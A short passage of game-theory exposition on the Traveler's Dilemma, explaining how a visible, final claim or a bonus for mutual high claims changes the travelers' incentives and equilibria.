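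Seeing the other traveler's final claim would help more. If Pete sees Lucy write 100 in ink, he writes 99, so she gets 97 and he gets 101. In general, a first traveler who claims 100 can count on 99 − *R*, which is better than the equilibrium payoff of 2 for any penalty *R* below 97. But the claim must be both visible and final, so a promise, a claim that nobody sees or a plan that the traveler can still revise is not enough.

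The manager could also change the payoffs by adding a bonus for both travelers if both claim 100. Undercutting is no longer profitable once the bonus exceeds *R* − 1, which is 1 dollar when the penalty is 2 and 49 dollars when it is 50. (100, 100) then becomes an equilibrium, but (2, 2) remains one too, so the travelers would still have to trust each other, as the hunters do.
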